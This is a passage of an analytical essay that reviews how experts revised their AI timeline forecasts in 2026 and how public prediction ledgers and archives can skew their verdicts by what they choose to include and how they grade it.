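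Others revised their predictions in the same month. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reports that experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as early as 2027, because AI is speeding up research. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) wrote that enormous changes might come within months, not years, and that he gave considerable weight to Christiano's words.

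These revisions aren't independent. Häggström was responding to Patel's interview with Christiano. Patel relied on METR's report, as the AI Futures Project had, and Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, who worked on *AI 2027*, for working on the essay with him. The revisions therefore amount to one or two pieces of evidence, much as the three Fukushima meltdowns count as one accident.

Mowshowitz argues that so many people changed their predictions at once mostly because they had failed to update earlier, even though Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. "What did you expect a METR report from inside Anthropic to say?" he asked. He has a point, but outside confirmation has some value when companies gain from sounding impressive.

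Suppose a forecaster thought it 60% likely that the companies were describing their progress accurately. She gave automated AI research by 2028 a 40% chance if they were and a 10% chance if they weren't, so her overall estimate should have been 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10% = 28%. When METR confirms the companies' account, she should raise her estimate to 40%. Someone who jumps from 10% to 40% on the same report had been giving the companies' account no chance of being accurate, which is the failure Mowshowitz describes.

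Mood probably also affected the forecasts, which swung back and forth while the technology improved steadily. 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines* recounts how early dates for AGI became popular when OpenAI released its first reasoning models in late 2024, lost favour during 2025 and returned early in 2026, while AI kept getting "a bit more useful every month".

### Those who were not persuaded

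Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast at the end of November. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI will set off runaway progress in the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about what happens when AI does research with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Kokotajlo thinks better AI will use the same resources so much more efficiently that years of progress will take months. Erdil accepts that some feedback of this kind exists but sees too little evidence that it would last for many rounds. METR's report doesn't settle this, because METR measured how fast Anthropic was improving while the company's computing power was also growing.

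What happens by the end of 2029 will not fully settle which of them is right. If Erdil gives the explosion a 20% chance by then and Kokotajlo gives it 50%, someone who trusts them equally now should be 62% confident in Erdil's view if it doesn't come, and 71% confident in Kokotajlo's if it does. Erdil, who is hardly a sceptic about AI's abilities, also made predictions that readers can check sooner. He expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game sold on Steam, the largest online store for computer games, and AI-controlled robots will fold laundry at about human speed.

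In September, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert gave a different reason for caution in *Where I stand on RSI* (2026). He thinks the competitive culture of San Francisco's AI companies amplifies every worry. He recalls the warnings of 2023 and 2024, many of them about freely available models, and says that the main risks didn't appear when predicted. That should make people trust the same forecasters somewhat less, but it has little bearing on evidence that appeared only in 2026. The risks could also come later than predicted, as several of the harms OpenAI feared from GPT-2 did.

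*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Ramez Naam, 2026) also argued against runaway progress. The blogger Noah Smith introduces Naam as someone who foresaw the boom in solar power and batteries by 2011, long before most people did. This shows that Naam isn't naturally skeptical of fast progress, but it is weaker evidence about AI, since being right about falling solar panel prices may not give him special insight into whether software can improve itself.

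The four questions from the start give a mixed picture:

| Person | Could events refute the claim? | Who checked it | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zitron | Often, until late 2025 | Luu, a critic | He used fewer dates |
| Amodei | Yes, apart from whose code he meant | AI Forecast Ledger | He applied the claim to fewer companies |
| Todd | Yes | Todd himself | He says he now extends trends differently |
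| Patel | Yes, but he gave no probability | Nobody yet | He brought his date forward by several years |
| Christiano | Yes, by late 2027, if nobody slows down | Nobody yet | His forecast is too recent to judge |

Nobody in the table has had a full record scored by someone whom both supporters and opponents would trust.

### How a ledger's entries decide its verdict

Several websites now keep public lists of AI predictions. These lists preserve old claims, but the choice of which predictions to include can determine the overall result before anyone grades them.

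The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) sorts its entries into "open" and "closed (falsified)", with no category for predictions that came true. Its closed entries are failed promises of fast progress, such as Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's 1958 claim that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years (it took 39) and Hinton's remark about radiologists. The archive omits researchers' forecast that AI would need until 2054 to solve a famous mathematics problem, which was wrong by 28 years.

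Optimists might make 60 predictions of fast progress and sceptics 60 predictions of slow progress, with 20 of each coming true. An archive of failed promises would then list the optimists' 40 failures and none of their successes, and an archive of failed dismissals would do the same for the sceptics. Every entry in both could be accurate, but a reader of either archive couldn't tell which side forecasts better.

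A prediction's deadline can also come from the archive rather than the forecaster. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second, "either now or in the near future". His entry in the archive had a deadline of 2021 and was then closed as false. A deadline of 2026 might have led to a different verdict.

By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its 11 forecasts, marking one as a hit and four as missed. This 20% success rate doesn't represent AI forecasting in general, because the ledger collects "the loudest public predictions". These tend to be bold promises with short deadlines, so they are settled first. Its longer-range forecasts, such as Demis Hassabis's estimate of five to ten years for AGI, are still open.

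The ledger's only hit is also odd. It is a prediction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, in a bet with Christiano that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In the exchange behind the bet, Yudkowsky had put the chance at no less than 16%, and Christiano had put it at 8%. Yudkowsky deserves credit for being closer, but at 16% his Brier score is 0.71. A ledger that records only hits and misses doesn't distinguish a confident, correct forecast from one that called the event unlikely but came closer than a rival's. If an event didn't happen, a forecaster who had called it 80% likely would also get the same mark for failure as one who had been certain of it.

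State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) avoids selective memory because the yearly report grades all of its predictions a year after publishing them. Since 2018 it has recorded 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if each partial success counts as half a hit.

However, the report grades its own predictions, sometimes generously. It predicted that a media company would face an investigation over misuse of generative AI in the 2024 American election, and counted this as a partial success with the comment "Not yet, but there's still time". In the latest round it recorded two hits, five partial successes and three misses, a success rate of 20% if partial successes count as zero and 45% if they count as half. Self-grading can produce much larger errors. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil often say that 86% of his predictions came true, but Luu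 checked the same predictions and found that only 7% had.

The report's 48% is also hard to interpret because the forecasts have no probabilities. The list mixes long shots, for which 48% would be impressive, with safe bets, for which it would be poor. One forecast for 2027 reads, in full, "AGI 2027", so the graders can decide next year what it meant.

Using AI to judge predictions doesn't remove these problems. AI Forecast Ledger has two AI models check its verdicts separately, and the AI Prophecy Index, a similar site, warns readers to check the source before relying on its AI-assisted assessments. Two models can give the same verdict on whether a claim met the stated test even when the test doesn't fit the claim, as with Hinton's remark about radiologists.

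A fairer ledger would list people chosen before anyone had looked at their results. For an earlier audit of futurists, Luu used Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists so that he could not pick mainly people he already thought were wrong. A ledger of AI forecasters could do the same and then record every dated claim those people make, including claims that something will not happen. Unlike "AI will do this by 2027", a claim that "AI won't do this any time soon" has no set date for checking it, so it can stand for decades unless somebody asks its author for one.
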